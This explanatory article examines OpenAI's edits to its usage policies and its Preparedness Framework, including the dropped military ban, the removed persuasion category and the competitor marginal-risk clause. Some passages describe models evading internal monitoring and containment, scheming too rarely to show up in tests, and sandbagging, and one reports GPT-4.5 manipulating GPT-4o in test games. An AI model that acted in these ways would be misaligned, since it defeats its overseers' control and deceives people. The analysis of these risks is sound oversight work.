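# The Watchtower's record of OpenAI's policy edits and version 2 of its Preparedness Framework

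## The Watchtower and OpenAI's edits to its usage policies and safety pages

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, publishes several documents about safety and revises them often. Its usage policies list what customers may not do with its models. Its safety pages describe to the public how it tests and filters the models. Its Preparedness Framework, first issued in December 2023, sets out how it tests models for capabilities that could cause severe harm, and what it requires of itself before developing or releasing them. OpenAI wrote that framework voluntarily and could change it at will. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

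The Midas Project, a US nonprofit, keeps a public log called the Watchtower, which records changes to AI companies' safety policies and alleged violations of them. Reporters independently found some of OpenAI's best-known edits. Comparing OpenAI's old and new texts settles many questions about wording.

### The Midas Project and its log

The Midas Project says it was founded in early 2024. It relies on donations, and most of its workers are unpaid volunteers. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, came from animal advocacy. In the post that launched its first big campaign, the group said it was following the activists who pushed US food companies to give up eggs from caged hens. Their method was to pick a company that lagged behind its industry, tell the public, and ask for one specific change. The first target was Cognition, a startup that sells an autonomous coding agent and had published no policy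 on risk evaluation. Johnston explained that Cognition was too small to ignore a campaign, and that the group would target bigger developers later.

Readers of that post asked who was behind the organisation, since its website named nobody. Johnston replied that public filings would disclose funding and leadership, and that contributors needed some protection from powerful enemies. The post also disclosed that Johnston was a volunteer and board member at PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development.

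In June 2025, the Midas Project and another advocacy group released a long dossier on OpenAI. Their announcement, Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), described it as the story of an idealistic nonprofit turned "unaccountable Big Tech giant". The Midas Project also gathered more than 10,000 signatures for an open letter about OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI sent subpoenas to nonprofit critics, including the Midas Project, as Johnston recounts in the Future of Life Institute's *Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics*. The Midas Project accepts no direct corporate contributions from companies in the industries it monitors, including OpenAI and its rivals, or from those companies' leaders.

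The Watchtower's publisher is a party to the dispute with OpenAI. This hardly matters for deleted sentences, which anyone can check by comparing the two versions, but it matters more for alleged violations, which require judging what a commitment meant and whether OpenAI's conduct fell short of it.

The Watchtower holds both kinds of entry. Gallagher sorts recent ones by whether the company evaded its rules, ignored them or changed them in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article in the Midas Project's newsletter. One entry, about Google, illustrates how the group works. Google had promised in writing to run new evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities". On 12 February 2026 it shipped a new version of Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, which scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The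 Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had run further tests. A week after that release, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the Midas Project inferred that Deep Think had been running on the new model from the start. Gallagher rightly hedges that inference and reports Google's answers in enough detail for a reader to disagree.

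Its work on OpenAI includes an allegation of the same type, about the release of the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, which Fortune (2026) also reported.

Tracking a changed text is simpler, since it only requires comparing the page with an earlier copy and publishing the difference. In March 2025 the Midas Project noticed that Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, had deleted from its website the safety commitments it made to the Biden administration in 2023. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company still intended to honour them, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). Comparing texts can show that a promise was removed from a page, but only the company can say whether it has also dropped the promise, and it can only state its intentions until the promise is tested.

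### Degrees of silence

Strictly, a silent edit is a change to a published policy that the company neither announces nor lists in the document's change log. When reporters write that a company "quietly" changed something, they often mean something weaker. OpenAI's usage policies have a change log that goes back to February 2021, so readers can check what someone who read only the log would have learned about each edit.

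In some cases that person would have learned nearly everything. For example, OpenAI announced a new text with thirty days' notice in the latest entry of its *Usage policies* (2026), dated 21 October 2026. The entry lists the subjects that changed: training other models on OpenAI's outputs, protections for children and teens, high-stakes uses, and approval for national security and law enforcement work. A link at the top of the page leads to the previous version.

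In other cases OpenAI logged an update and left out, or blurred, what the update did. The whole note for 29 January 2025 is that OpenAI had updated its policies "to clarify prohibitions under applicable laws". To clarify a rule may mean restating it or adding to it, and the reader cannot tell which without the old text. (The October 2026 note leans on the same verb, though it at least tells the reader where to look.)

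Some edits can be detected only from copies that other people saved. Strictly speaking, only these edits are silent. An edit with an incomplete note is harder to judge. Readers learn from the note that something changed, but an innocuous description also gives them a reason not to compare the versions.

### The ban on "military and warfare"

OpenAI's most discussed edit has an incomplete note of this sort. On 10 January 2024 the company replaced its usage policies, describing the new ones in its log as "clearer" and as giving "more service-specific guidance". They were "more readable", according to a notice quoted by The Independent. Two days later, The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported what the log entry had left out. Hardly anyone had noticed until then, according to Palazzolo's *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You*.

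| In force | What OpenAI prohibited |
| --- | --- |
| Until 10 January 2024 | "Activity that has high risk of physical harm", including "weapons development" and "military and warfare" |
| From 10 January 2024 | Using the service "to harm yourself or others", with "develop or use weapons" as an example |
| From 20 November 2026 | Weapons development, procurement or use; also national security, law enforcement or intelligence purposes "without our review and approval" |

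The Intercept asked outside experts about the first two texts. Heidy Khlaaf, engineering director at the security firm Trail of Bits, thought the old policy plainly disallowed military work, while the new one stressed flexibility and compliance with the law. Much weapons development is lawful, so a legal standard would allow it. Khlaaf also worried that language models, which produce false and biased output, would make military operations less precise and add to civilian deaths. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, found the new language vague and wondered how OpenAI meant to enforce it. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, pointed out that a ban on weapons still allows OpenAI to support the operations around them, including command and control. Suchman thought it would be disingenuous to do that and deny any part in the weapons'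 use.

OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix first replied that the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember, now that ordinary users could build their own chatbots with its tools. Asked whether the ban on harm covered all military use, Felix declined to say, and repeated that nobody, including the military, could use the technology to develop weapons, injure people, destroy property or break into systems. In a later email, which The Intercept added to its article on 16 January, OpenAI said it wanted to pursue some national security uses, such as cybersecurity tools with the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and that the goal of the update was "to provide clarity and the ability to have these discussions". On the same day, Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice-president of global affairs, said at Davos that the company was working with the Department of Defense on AI tools, including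 open-source cybersecurity tools, according to NBC San Diego.

Readability is a reason to shorten a list of examples, but it does not explain why OpenAI kept weapons on the list and removed military and warfare. The second answer, that the old wording prevented work OpenAI wanted to do, does explain it. That is a respectable reason, since tools that make open-source software safer need not hurt anyone, and a blanket ban would have ruled them out when the customer was the Pentagon. OpenAI could have given this reason in one line of the change log, but instead gave it to a reporter after the story had run.

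In OpenAI's defense, it dated and logged the rewrite, which altered much of the page. The old ban may also have had less effect than it appeared to. The Intercept had reported the year before that OpenAI would not say whether it would enforce the ban, and a review of custom chatbots suggested that US military personnel were already using the technology for paperwork. The Intercept itself called the practical consequences of the change unclear.

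OpenAI's limits on military use are clearer now. In 2026 it signed an agreement with the Pentagon for classified work, for which it lists three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions. In the same statement it criticises other laboratories for relying mainly on usage policies as their safeguard in national security deployments. By OpenAI's own account, a usage policy is weak protection on its own, which is a reason not to read too much into a change of its wording in either direction. Under the policy in force since November 2026, OpenAI approves national security uses partner by partner and requires partners to preserve human judgment over the use of force. This differs from both the blanket ban and the loose text that replaced it, and this time the log entry mentions the change.

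### Other edits, and some false alarms

A year after the military edit, OpenAI removed a phrase about political bias from a policy paper without notice. It published the paper, an "economic blueprint" of proposals for US AI policy, on Monday 13 January 2025. The Information described a version in which OpenAI proposed that developers train models to be "politically unbiased by default", while letting users choose their own preferences. By the next day the phrase was gone. Xinhua's *OpenAI revises policy doc to remove reference to "politically unbiased" AI* (2025), relaying a TechCrunch report, dates the revised draft to the same Monday, so the original seems to have been public for only a few hours, or perhaps appeared only in advance copies. A spokesperson said that OpenAI had cut the phrase to "streamline" the paper, and that other documents made the point about objectivity, including its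 Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave.

This change fits the strict definition of a silent edit, but it matters little, because a lobbying paper binds nobody and the reply is easy to check against the Model Spec. It is mostly useful as a reminder that an edit's importance doesn't depend on whether it was silent, since the military edit had a note in the log and mattered far more.

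OpenAI's October 2025 rewrite merged its rules into what the log calls "a universal set of policies across OpenAI products and services". OpenAI did not hide the text, since a copy of its *Usage policies* survives from 3 October, before the new rules took effect on the 29th. But on 3 November several outlets wrongly reported that ChatGPT would no longer give legal or financial advice. PPC Land traced the story to a single account, Nexta, which had noticed the updated policy and misread language that was not new.

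Older copies of the policy show that OpenAI restricted professional advice well before the autumn of 2025, though it has changed the scope and wording over the years. The 15 February 2023 version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023) barred "offering tailored legal advice without a qualified person reviewing the information", with a similar line for financial advice. A separate line forbade telling people whether they had a particular health condition. The current text has one general rule against building or offering AI tools that give others "tailored advice that requires a license" without a licensed professional's involvement.

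The versions of February 2023 and November 2026 also differ in ways that news outlets did not report. In 2023 OpenAI banned the use of its models for adult content, adult industries and dating apps. It also required chatbots to disclose that they were automated, and consumer products in medicine, finance and law to carry a disclaimer about AI's limitations. None of these three rules is in the current usage policies, which restrict sexual content mainly where it involves minors, violence or a lack of consent. OpenAI may have moved some of this into other documents. But none of the four updates it has logged since 2023 mentions adult content, disclosure or disclaimers, so the log doesn't show when or why the rules were removed, and a saved copy of the page is a better record of what OpenAI used to require.

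There is no change log for OpenAI's mission statement, which appears in the tax forms it files as a nonprofit. Gioino (2026) reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that the word "safely" disappeared from the statement in a form released in November 2025, around the time of OpenAI's restructuring. The programmer Simon Willison used software for tracking code changes to compare the statements year by year. In 2018 OpenAI removed a passage about openly sharing its plans and capabilities, and in 2020 it cut "as a whole" from "benefit humanity as a whole". These edits are evidence about emphasis more than about rules, since a mission statement doesn't regulate any particular release.

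However, OpenAI's safety page illustrates a weakness of automated comparison. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that saves copies of company policies and uses software to compare them, recorded on 24 May 2026 that the page had shrunk from eleven sentences to eight, losing three on safety testing and real-world feedback. Four days later, ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Safety Standards* (2026) counted six added sentences, for a total of fourteen. On 2 June, ConductAtlas reported eleven sentences and again described the removal of three about testing and feedback.

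OpenAI may have rewritten the page three times in ten days, but it is at least as likely that the site showed different versions to different visitors, or that the program captured more of the page on some visits than on others. ConductAtlas rated both removals as low in severity and judged that the commitments had stayed much the same. In another record, on the usage policies between 29 June and 26 July, it counted two modified sentences and then concluded that the text before and after was identical. Someone could turn the May record into a headline about OpenAI deleting its promises on safety testing. A change flagged by a program like this is a reason to read both copies, and the same caution applies to any log of edits, including the Watchtower.

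### Version 1 of the Preparedness Framework

Edits to the Preparedness Framework carry more weight, because there OpenAI binds itself and not its customers. It published version 1, formally the Preparedness Framework (Beta), on 18 December 2023. The company undertook to track four categories of risk:

- cybersecurity, such as help with breaking into well-defended systems
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
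- persuasion, meaning a model's power to change what people believe or do
- model autonomy, which includes a model that can copy or improve itself and escape human control.

OpenAI rated each model low, medium, high or critical in each category, once without mitigations and once with them. Mitigations are safeguards that lower the risk, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI could release a model only if its rating with mitigations was medium or below, and could continue developing it only if that rating was high or below.

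Version 1 of the Preparedness Framework rated a model as high risk if it could help a person with basic training in biology create a biological threat. OpenAI could keep working on such a model internally, but could release it only after showing that its safeguards reduced the risk to medium. Fortune (2025) summarized this as a promise not to release any model that presented more than a medium risk. That summary is accurate but omits how much the decision depended on OpenAI's own judgment of its safeguards.

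Under version 1, several people and groups at OpenAI took part in that judgment, and no outside body had a vote. A Preparedness team did the technical work: research, evaluations, monitoring and forecasts of coming risks. It compiled this work in regular reports to the internal Safety Advisory Group, with recommendations on what the company needed to change. The group reviewed the evidence and advised the leadership. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive named, made the decision, and the board of directors could reverse it.

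OpenAI replaced version 1 of its Preparedness Framework with version 2 on 15 April 2025 and was rewriting version 2 by August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

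## The April 2025 rewrite and the removal of persuasion

In version 2, OpenAI kept the basic procedure of version 1 but changed which capabilities it covers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) divides them into Tracked Categories, which the company must measure and prepare safeguards for with each covered release, and Research Categories, which it studies but which don't meet its criteria for tracking. Both concern severe harm, by which OpenAI means that thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or that economic losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

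| | Version 1 (December 2023) | Version 2 (April 2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tracked Categories | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; model autonomy | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Research Categories | None | Long-range autonomy; sandbagging (underperforming on tests); autonomous replication and adaptation; undermining safeguards; nuclear and radiological |
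| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, Critical |
| Condition for release | Medium or below, after safeguards | At High, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Condition for further development | High or below, after safeguards | At Critical, sufficient safeguards during development too |
| Main documents | One scorecard | A Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report |

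A capability is High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it creates a new route. OpenAI dropped the lower levels because they had not affected its decisions in practice. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz regretted losing them because they gave outsiders a scale for comparing models. He called the new release rule a retreat, but concluded that it changes little in practice because, under both versions, OpenAI responds to a high-risk model by adding safeguards and then releasing it.

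The separate reports fix a mistake in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), where the plan was to check safeguards by rerunning the capability tests on the safeguarded model. A model that refuses dangerous questions would pass, even if users could easily trick it into answering. Zach Stein-Perlman, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called this plan "deeply confused", and OpenAI now describes it as flawed too. A Safeguards Report instead sets out the ways harm could occur, the safeguards against each, and the evidence that those safeguards work.

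### The change log and its gaps

OpenAI announced the rewrite the same day in a post, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), and wrote that it would handle persuasion risks outside the framework. An appendix to version 2 lists twelve changes. Item 4 covers persuasion, and item 10 "deprioritizes" safety drills, the emergency exercises that version 1 recommended at least once a year.

Mowshowitz nevertheless warned readers not to rely on the appendix because it is incomplete. OpenAI never presented it as complete, since the list opens with the words "Key changes include". But a comparison of the two texts turns up a good deal that the log omits or covers with a general phrase:

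| Subject | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuned test models | Tests on versions fine-tuned for each kind of misuse | Fine-tuning given as an example of what to do "if the weights will be released" |
| Timing of tests | Before, during and after training, and whenever effective computing power more than doubles | Before covered releases, and during development if OpenAI's forecasts justify it |
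| Outside checks | Independent third parties audit the test results | Third parties test models if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and testing is feasible |
| Internal reports | Monthly by default, to the Safety Advisory Group, leadership and board | No fixed schedule |
| Board of directors | Receives documentation without having to ask | A board committee can require reports |
| Unforeseen risks | A continual search for "unknown unknowns" | A periodic review of the Tracked Categories |
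| Critical level for AI research | A model that can do AI research fully autonomously | A superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the 2024 time, sustained for several months |
| Publication of results | No explicit promise | Results for major releases, with possible redactions |

OpenAI's list of changes also omits an improvement, the promise to publish results. OpenAI lowered the threshold for Critical in cybersecurity too, from a model that can find and exploit flaws in all software to one that can do so in many well-defended critical systems, so its strictest rules now apply sooner. The list therefore leaves out changes that strengthen the framework as well as changes that weaken it, but most of the unlisted changes replace a fixed duty with one that OpenAI applies at its own discretion.

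OpenAI may already have been neglecting some of those duties. Stein-Perlman writes that it ignored its commitments on audits and fine-tuned test models, and calls the new wording on outside review "weaker but more honest". Critics can still hold a company to a promise it isn't keeping, even if the promise does little good directly.

Reviewers disagreed about the removal of the "unknown unknowns" category. Stein-Perlman welcomed it, saying the category had never made sense and OpenAI had ignored it. Mowshowitz argued that the point of the category was to treat unforeseen dangers as a threat before anyone could name them, and that a promise to revise the framework once they become known is no substitute. Version 1 gave the category a row on its sample scorecard but no thresholds, so it is hard to see how it could have stopped a release. The loss is procedural, because version 1 made a particular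 team responsible for looking for new risks and arguing for their inclusion.

### Tests of fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a narrower set of examples. A tester who fine-tunes a model on virology problems can learn how capable someone could make it at virology, while an ordinary test may show only what the model does as sold. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had argued in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* that only OpenAI had committed to this kind of testing. He called the commitment laudable but found limited evidence that the company was following through.

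After the rewrite, Adler wrote on X that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", according to Goldman and Kahn (2025) in Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Adler was also "overall happy" to see an update, which nobody had required and which had probably taken a lot of work. Fortune's paraphrase, that version 2 no longer requires safety tests of fine-tuned models, is slightly overstated. Under version 2, OpenAI aims to measure what its assumed attacker could get out of a model, so the testing depends on that attacker's access. If OpenAI planned to release a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it would fine-tune the model for testing. Letting customers fine-tune an existing model can also count as a new deployment that needs fresh review. For every model, OpenAI says it will test a version that almost never refuses, which may take some extra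 training.

This reasoning is sound for an attacker who can only prompt ChatGPT, but weaker for one who steals the weights and can fine-tune them at leisure. OpenAI takes that threat seriously enough to require special security for High models.

OpenAI's testing practice may have changed before its policy did. The *GPT-4o System Card*, OpenAI's safety document for a model released in 2024, includes "custom training where relevant" among its test methods, and one biology test used a research version trained to answer without refusing. The *GPT-4.5 System Card*, from February 2025, lists custom prompting and scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools or work in steps) but not fine-tuning, and warns that fine-tuning might bring out more capability than the tests did.

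Item 6 of the change log describes all of this as providing "more detail on our capability elicitation approach". That is true, but it leaves out that a duty became narrower. The "clarifications" in the log of OpenAI's usage policies have the same defect.

### Misalignment during internal use

Stein-Perlman thought version 2 "clearly better" overall, though "totally inadequate". The biggest improvement was on the risk that a model OpenAI is using internally will be misaligned, meaning that it acts against its developers' intentions. In version 1, OpenAI had written only one sentence on alignment, asking for "dependable evidence" that a critical-risk model would not start dangerous tasks uninstructed. In version 2, a model with High cybersecurity capability needs safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI deploys it internally on a large scale, because such a model could get past the company's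 own monitoring and containment.

OpenAI can meet this requirement by showing, for example, that the model cannot act autonomously, that it reliably follows instructions, or that overseers would catch it. Stein-Perlman objected that testing a model's behaviour is weak evidence that it isn't scheming, because a model could take catastrophic actions so rarely that none turned up in tests. OpenAI also didn't specify how sure it must be. Both Stein-Perlman and Mowshowitz wanted the same safeguards for models with High self-improvement capability, which version 2 does not clearly require. Mowshowitz welcomed the sharper biological thresholds and the more explicit plan for safeguards, but on balance found version 2 "a step backwards", partly because of persuasion.

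### How OpenAI had rated persuasion

Version 1 rated a model's persuasiveness by the human content it could match. OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion is rare because it takes a lot of human effort, and that a model could make it almost free. Matching a low-quality article counted as low, and matching a typical op-ed or a conversation with an ordinary person counted as medium. A high rating meant matching a "country-wide change agent", which OpenAI thought could dramatically affect elections. A critical rating meant that a model could get almost anyone to act on a belief "that goes against their natural interest".

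The first worked example in version 1 was about persuasion. If a new model scored High, OpenAI would withhold it until safeguards brought the risk down to Medium, and would secure the weights against foreign disinformation groups.

GPT-4o did not come close to that. OpenAI compared its articles and chatbot conversations with articles by professional writers on selected political topics. The AI material was not more persuasive overall, but it was more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons, so OpenAI rated text persuasion marginally medium. It rated voice persuasion low. In a study of more than 3,800 participants, the model's audio clips had 78% of the effect of human clips, and its spoken conversations had 65% of the effect of human ones. A week later, the effects were close to zero. Persuasion was the only category in which GPT-4o scored above low, and it raised the model's overall rating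 to medium.

GPT-4.5 also scored medium for persuasion, in tests that involved no human subjects. In one game, OpenAI had the model play a con artist trying to get money from GPT-4o, which had just received $100. GPT-4.5 got a payment in 57% of conversations, often by asking for only two or three dollars. In another game, GPT-4.5 had to get GPT-4o to say a secret codeword without arousing suspicion, and it succeeded 72% of the time. These games measure skill at manipulating another chatbot, and it's unclear how well the results apply to voters. OpenAI wrote that it was reconsidering its approach because real-world persuasion also depends on personalisation, distribution and repeated exposure, and seven weeks later it dropped the category.

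### The five criteria

OpenAI says it removed persuasion because the framework covers risks that meet a specific definition of severe harm, and persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It doesn't go through the criteria, which require a Tracked Category to involve a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable.

The risk from persuasion seems both plausible and net new. A risk is plausible if OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm. Version 1 offered at least the start of one when it described Critical persuasion as "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states". A risk is net new if nobody could have brought about the outcome at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021. Although propaganda is ancient, holding millions of individual conversations at almost no cost is new.

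It is harder to say whether persuasion is measurable. Researchers can measure shifts in opinion quite precisely, but OpenAI's criterion requires tests that closely track the potential for severe harm, and nobody knows how large a shift would lead to a catastrophe. An AI safety researcher, speaking anonymously, told Fortune that persuasion is difficult to evaluate before release and is a more amorphous risk than a biological or cyber attack.

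How much harm persuasion could do depends on how capable the model is. A swung election does grave damage without necessarily killing thousands of people or costing hundreds of billions of dollars, so much of what worried OpenAI in 2023 falls outside version 2's definition of severe harm. But a model that could make almost anyone act against their own interest might well start a war. The definition also can't fully explain why OpenAI removed persuasion, because OpenAI tracked it for sixteen months under version 1, which defined catastrophic risk as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or "the severe harm or death of many individuals".

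The last criterion is that people would feel the harm immediately or have no feasible way to remedy it. Mowshowitz thought this was the only technical ground for excluding persuasion, and granted that leaving out harms that society can correct as they unfold makes some sense. But people under the influence of a very persuasive system may not want to correct anything. Such a system could also convince its users, and perhaps other AIs, that it was not dangerous. This is a good objection to excluding Critical persuasion, but it is weaker for models like GPT-4o, whose measured effects had mostly faded within a week.

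OpenAI had a reasonable case for no longer tracking persuasion, at least for the models it had at the time. It had a much weaker case for leaving persuasion out of the Research Categories, which cover capabilities that fail the criteria for tracking but could still "cause or contribute to severe harm", such as nuclear and radiological capabilities. Version 2 does mention deception under undermining safeguards and social engineering under long-range autonomy, both of which version 1 tested under persuasion, but none of its categories covers mass persuasion of the public.

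### OpenAI's defence and its critics

OpenAI argues that it has other ways to deal with persuasion. Its Model Spec forbids using its products to manipulate political views, it restricts the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and it investigates influence operations. It also says that many persuasion risks need society-wide solutions, and points to its work on standards and state laws for labelling AI-generated content.

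These rules about use and investigations of misuse are useful, but they limit what people do with a model after its release. A Tracked Category requires OpenAI to assess what the model can do before release, and to wait if the results are bad. Mowshowitz accepted that society should deal with medium-level persuasion, but argued that no social response could cope with a model at the Critical level.

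The experts whom Goldman and Kahn interviewed disagreed along similar lines. Oren Etzioni, founder of an organisation that fights AI-manipulated media, called the downgrade a mistake because language models are becoming more persuasive, and wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at Brookings, said it ignored people for whom persuasion could be especially dangerous, such as children and people under authoritarian governments. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be a troubling pattern if companies gave a risk lower priority just as their systems approached it.

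Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe was more neutral and thought it remained to be seen how the new approach would work in politics. The anonymous researcher thought terms of service were a reasonable way to handle malicious persuasion. Stein-Perlman, a critic of OpenAI's safety record, also agreed with the removal because he was somewhat worried about manipulation and deception but less worried about models changing people's views.

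### What experiments have found

Three months after the rewrite, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) published *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a much larger experiment than OpenAI's own. They tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale before and after talking to a model instructed to persuade them. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive model was a version of GPT-4o from 27 March 2025, less than three weeks before version 2. It moved opinion by 11.76 points relative to a control group, compared with 10.51 for GPT-4.5 and 8.62 for a GPT-4o version from August 2024.

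A shift of nearly twelve points from one short chat is large in politics, but it is far from making almost anyone act against their interest. Participants also reported opinions, which are easier to change than votes. In a follow-up a month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. This kind of persuasion lasts longer than OpenAI's voice tests suggested, but more than half of it fades on its own, which gives some support to treating it as remediable.

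Hackenburg and colleagues also found that ten times more computing power in training predicted a gain of only 1.59 points in persuasiveness, while the two GPT-4o versions, thought to be equal in size, differed by about twice that. Personalisation, one of the factors that OpenAI had stressed, added less than half a point on average. The most effective strategy was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence, or what looked like them. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

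When the researchers added a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least twelve candidate replies, a small open model rose from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. OpenAI's terms of service do not apply to people who run such a model on their own computers, so the company is right that it cannot solve the problem alone. But if training and prompting matter this much, a company also needs to test its own models each time it changes them, which is the sort of duty OpenAI gave up.

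The other experiment, reported in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), compared chatbots directly with human campaigners. In August 2025, researchers randomly assigned participants to watch a 30-to-60-second video of a human advocate, talk to one of four chatbots, or get no persuasive message. On questions with two possible answers, the chatbots had an average effect of 0.203 scale points (standard error 0.009), about one and a half times the 0.135 (0.013) for the human condition. The comparison is slightly uneven because a conversation gives a persuader more opportunities than a short video, but it suggests that chatbots had passed version 1's medium benchmark of ordinary human persuasion. Neither experiment shows anything like a "country-wide change agent", so OpenAI could probably have kept the category in 2025 without holding back a model.

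OpenAI took up manipulation again in May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework covers "harmful manipulation" alongside cyber offence, weapons and loss of control. It also lists risk tiers for manipulation, which shows that OpenAI can define levels of this risk when it has to. The company says that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, so the new document may reflect regulators' requirements more than a change of mind.

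## The clause on competitors that release without comparable safeguards

Version 2 also lets OpenAI lower the safeguards it requires if another company releases a system without comparable ones. This clause is section 4.3, headed "Marginal risk", meaning the risk that one company adds to the existing risk. In the change log, OpenAI describes the clause as its approach to "maintaining responsible safeguards" and "reinforcing responsible practices across the industry" if another company releases a High or Critical system. OpenAI doesn't mention in that entry that it might reduce its own safeguards.

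### What the clause requires

The clause applies when another frontier developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability in a Tracked Category, without safeguards comparable to those OpenAI has committed to. This includes unreleased systems, although OpenAI would struggle to find out about them. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, but the framework doesn't specify what evidence would be enough. OpenAI can then adjust its requirements only in the same capability area, so a rival's poorly safeguarded biology model wouldn't justify relaxing safeguards against hacking.

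OpenAI must also meet three conditions:

1. It assesses that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. It publicly acknowledges that it is making the adjustment.
3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to validate this.

OpenAI's leadership decides whether the first condition is met, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice. Outsiders could easily check whether OpenAI had made an acknowledgement, but OpenAI wouldn't have to name the rival or list the safeguards it was dropping. The clause also doesn't specify who would receive the information in the third condition. If the rival later improved its safeguards, the clause would not require OpenAI to restore its own.

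The blog post announcing version 2 describes the clause more briefly. OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if a rival "releases a high-risk system", which leaves out systems that a rival has only developed. It promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective" but did not add "than the other AI developer", so readers could easily miss that the comparison is with a company OpenAI considers careless. The post also does not mention sharing information. It is arguably stricter in one respect, because OpenAI would first confirm that "the risk landscape has actually changed", and not just that the rival had acted.

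### Baseline risk in section 4.2

Rivals' models can also affect OpenAI's decisions under section 4.2. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, one factor is the baseline risk from other companies' deployments, including any public evidence of their safeguards.

Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop most but not all attempts to misuse a model for biology. The group might find the remaining risk too high if no other company offered such a model. But if a rival already offered a similar model without safeguards, the group could decide that OpenAI's were sufficient. OpenAI's written requirement would not have changed, so the company would not have to meet the conditions in section 4.3.

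OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, with possible redactions, and this might reveal the role of baseline risk. OpenAI may also intend baseline risk only as context. But section 4.2 doesn't limit how much weight it can have, and OpenAI has no specific duty to announce that a rival's model affected its decision.

### The marginal-risk argument

OpenAI's stated reason for the clause is that a rival's careless system could raise the baseline risk and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. To justify lower safeguards, the argument needs four premises:

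1. What matters is the total risk from all AI systems, and not which company's model causes a disaster.
2. People who want to cause severe harm will use whichever capable model is least protected.
3. Once such a model is available, strict safeguards on OpenAI's models therefore prevent less harm than before.
4. Safeguards have costs, such as refusing legitimate researchers and delaying useful products.

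If all four hold, safeguards that were worth their cost before the rival's release may not be worth it afterwards.

The second premise is the weakest because it depends on how similar the models are. High capability covers a wide range, and an attacker who could get better help from OpenAI's model has a reason to try it even if a worse model has no safeguards. Mowshowitz warned that OpenAI could easily use the clause as an excuse when it doesn't apply, especially when the competitor is "importantly behind".

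The argument is also much stronger for misuse than for misalignment. A terrorist may need only one unprotected model, so a second adds little risk. But the chance that a rival's model might escape its developer's control doesn't make it any safer for OpenAI's model to escape, and the two risks roughly add up. The clause covers both misuse and misalignment without distinguishing between them.

### An example with invented numbers

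Suppose OpenAI has a model with High biological capability, and a rival then releases a similar model without safeguards. The table gives invented figures for the yearly chance of a catastrophe from all AI systems combined.

| | OpenAI keeps full safeguards | OpenAI relaxes its safeguards | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the rival's release | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.9 percentage points |
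| After the rival's release | 2.0% | 2.2% | 0.2 percentage points |

The rival has made a catastrophe twenty times as likely. OpenAI's full safeguards used to reduce the risk by 0.9 points and now reduce it by only 0.2, because most of the attackers they stop can use the rival's model instead.

OpenAI may relax its safeguards only if this doesn't "meaningfully" increase the overall risk, but it doesn't define that word. Suppose a rival's release raises the annual chance of a catastrophe from 0.1% to 2%, and relaxing OpenAI's safeguards would raise it to 2.2%. OpenAI's increase looks small beside the rival's because it raises the risk by only a tenth, but it is twice the entire risk that existed before the rival's release. If the catastrophe would kill 10,000 people, OpenAI's increase would add an expected 20 deaths a year.

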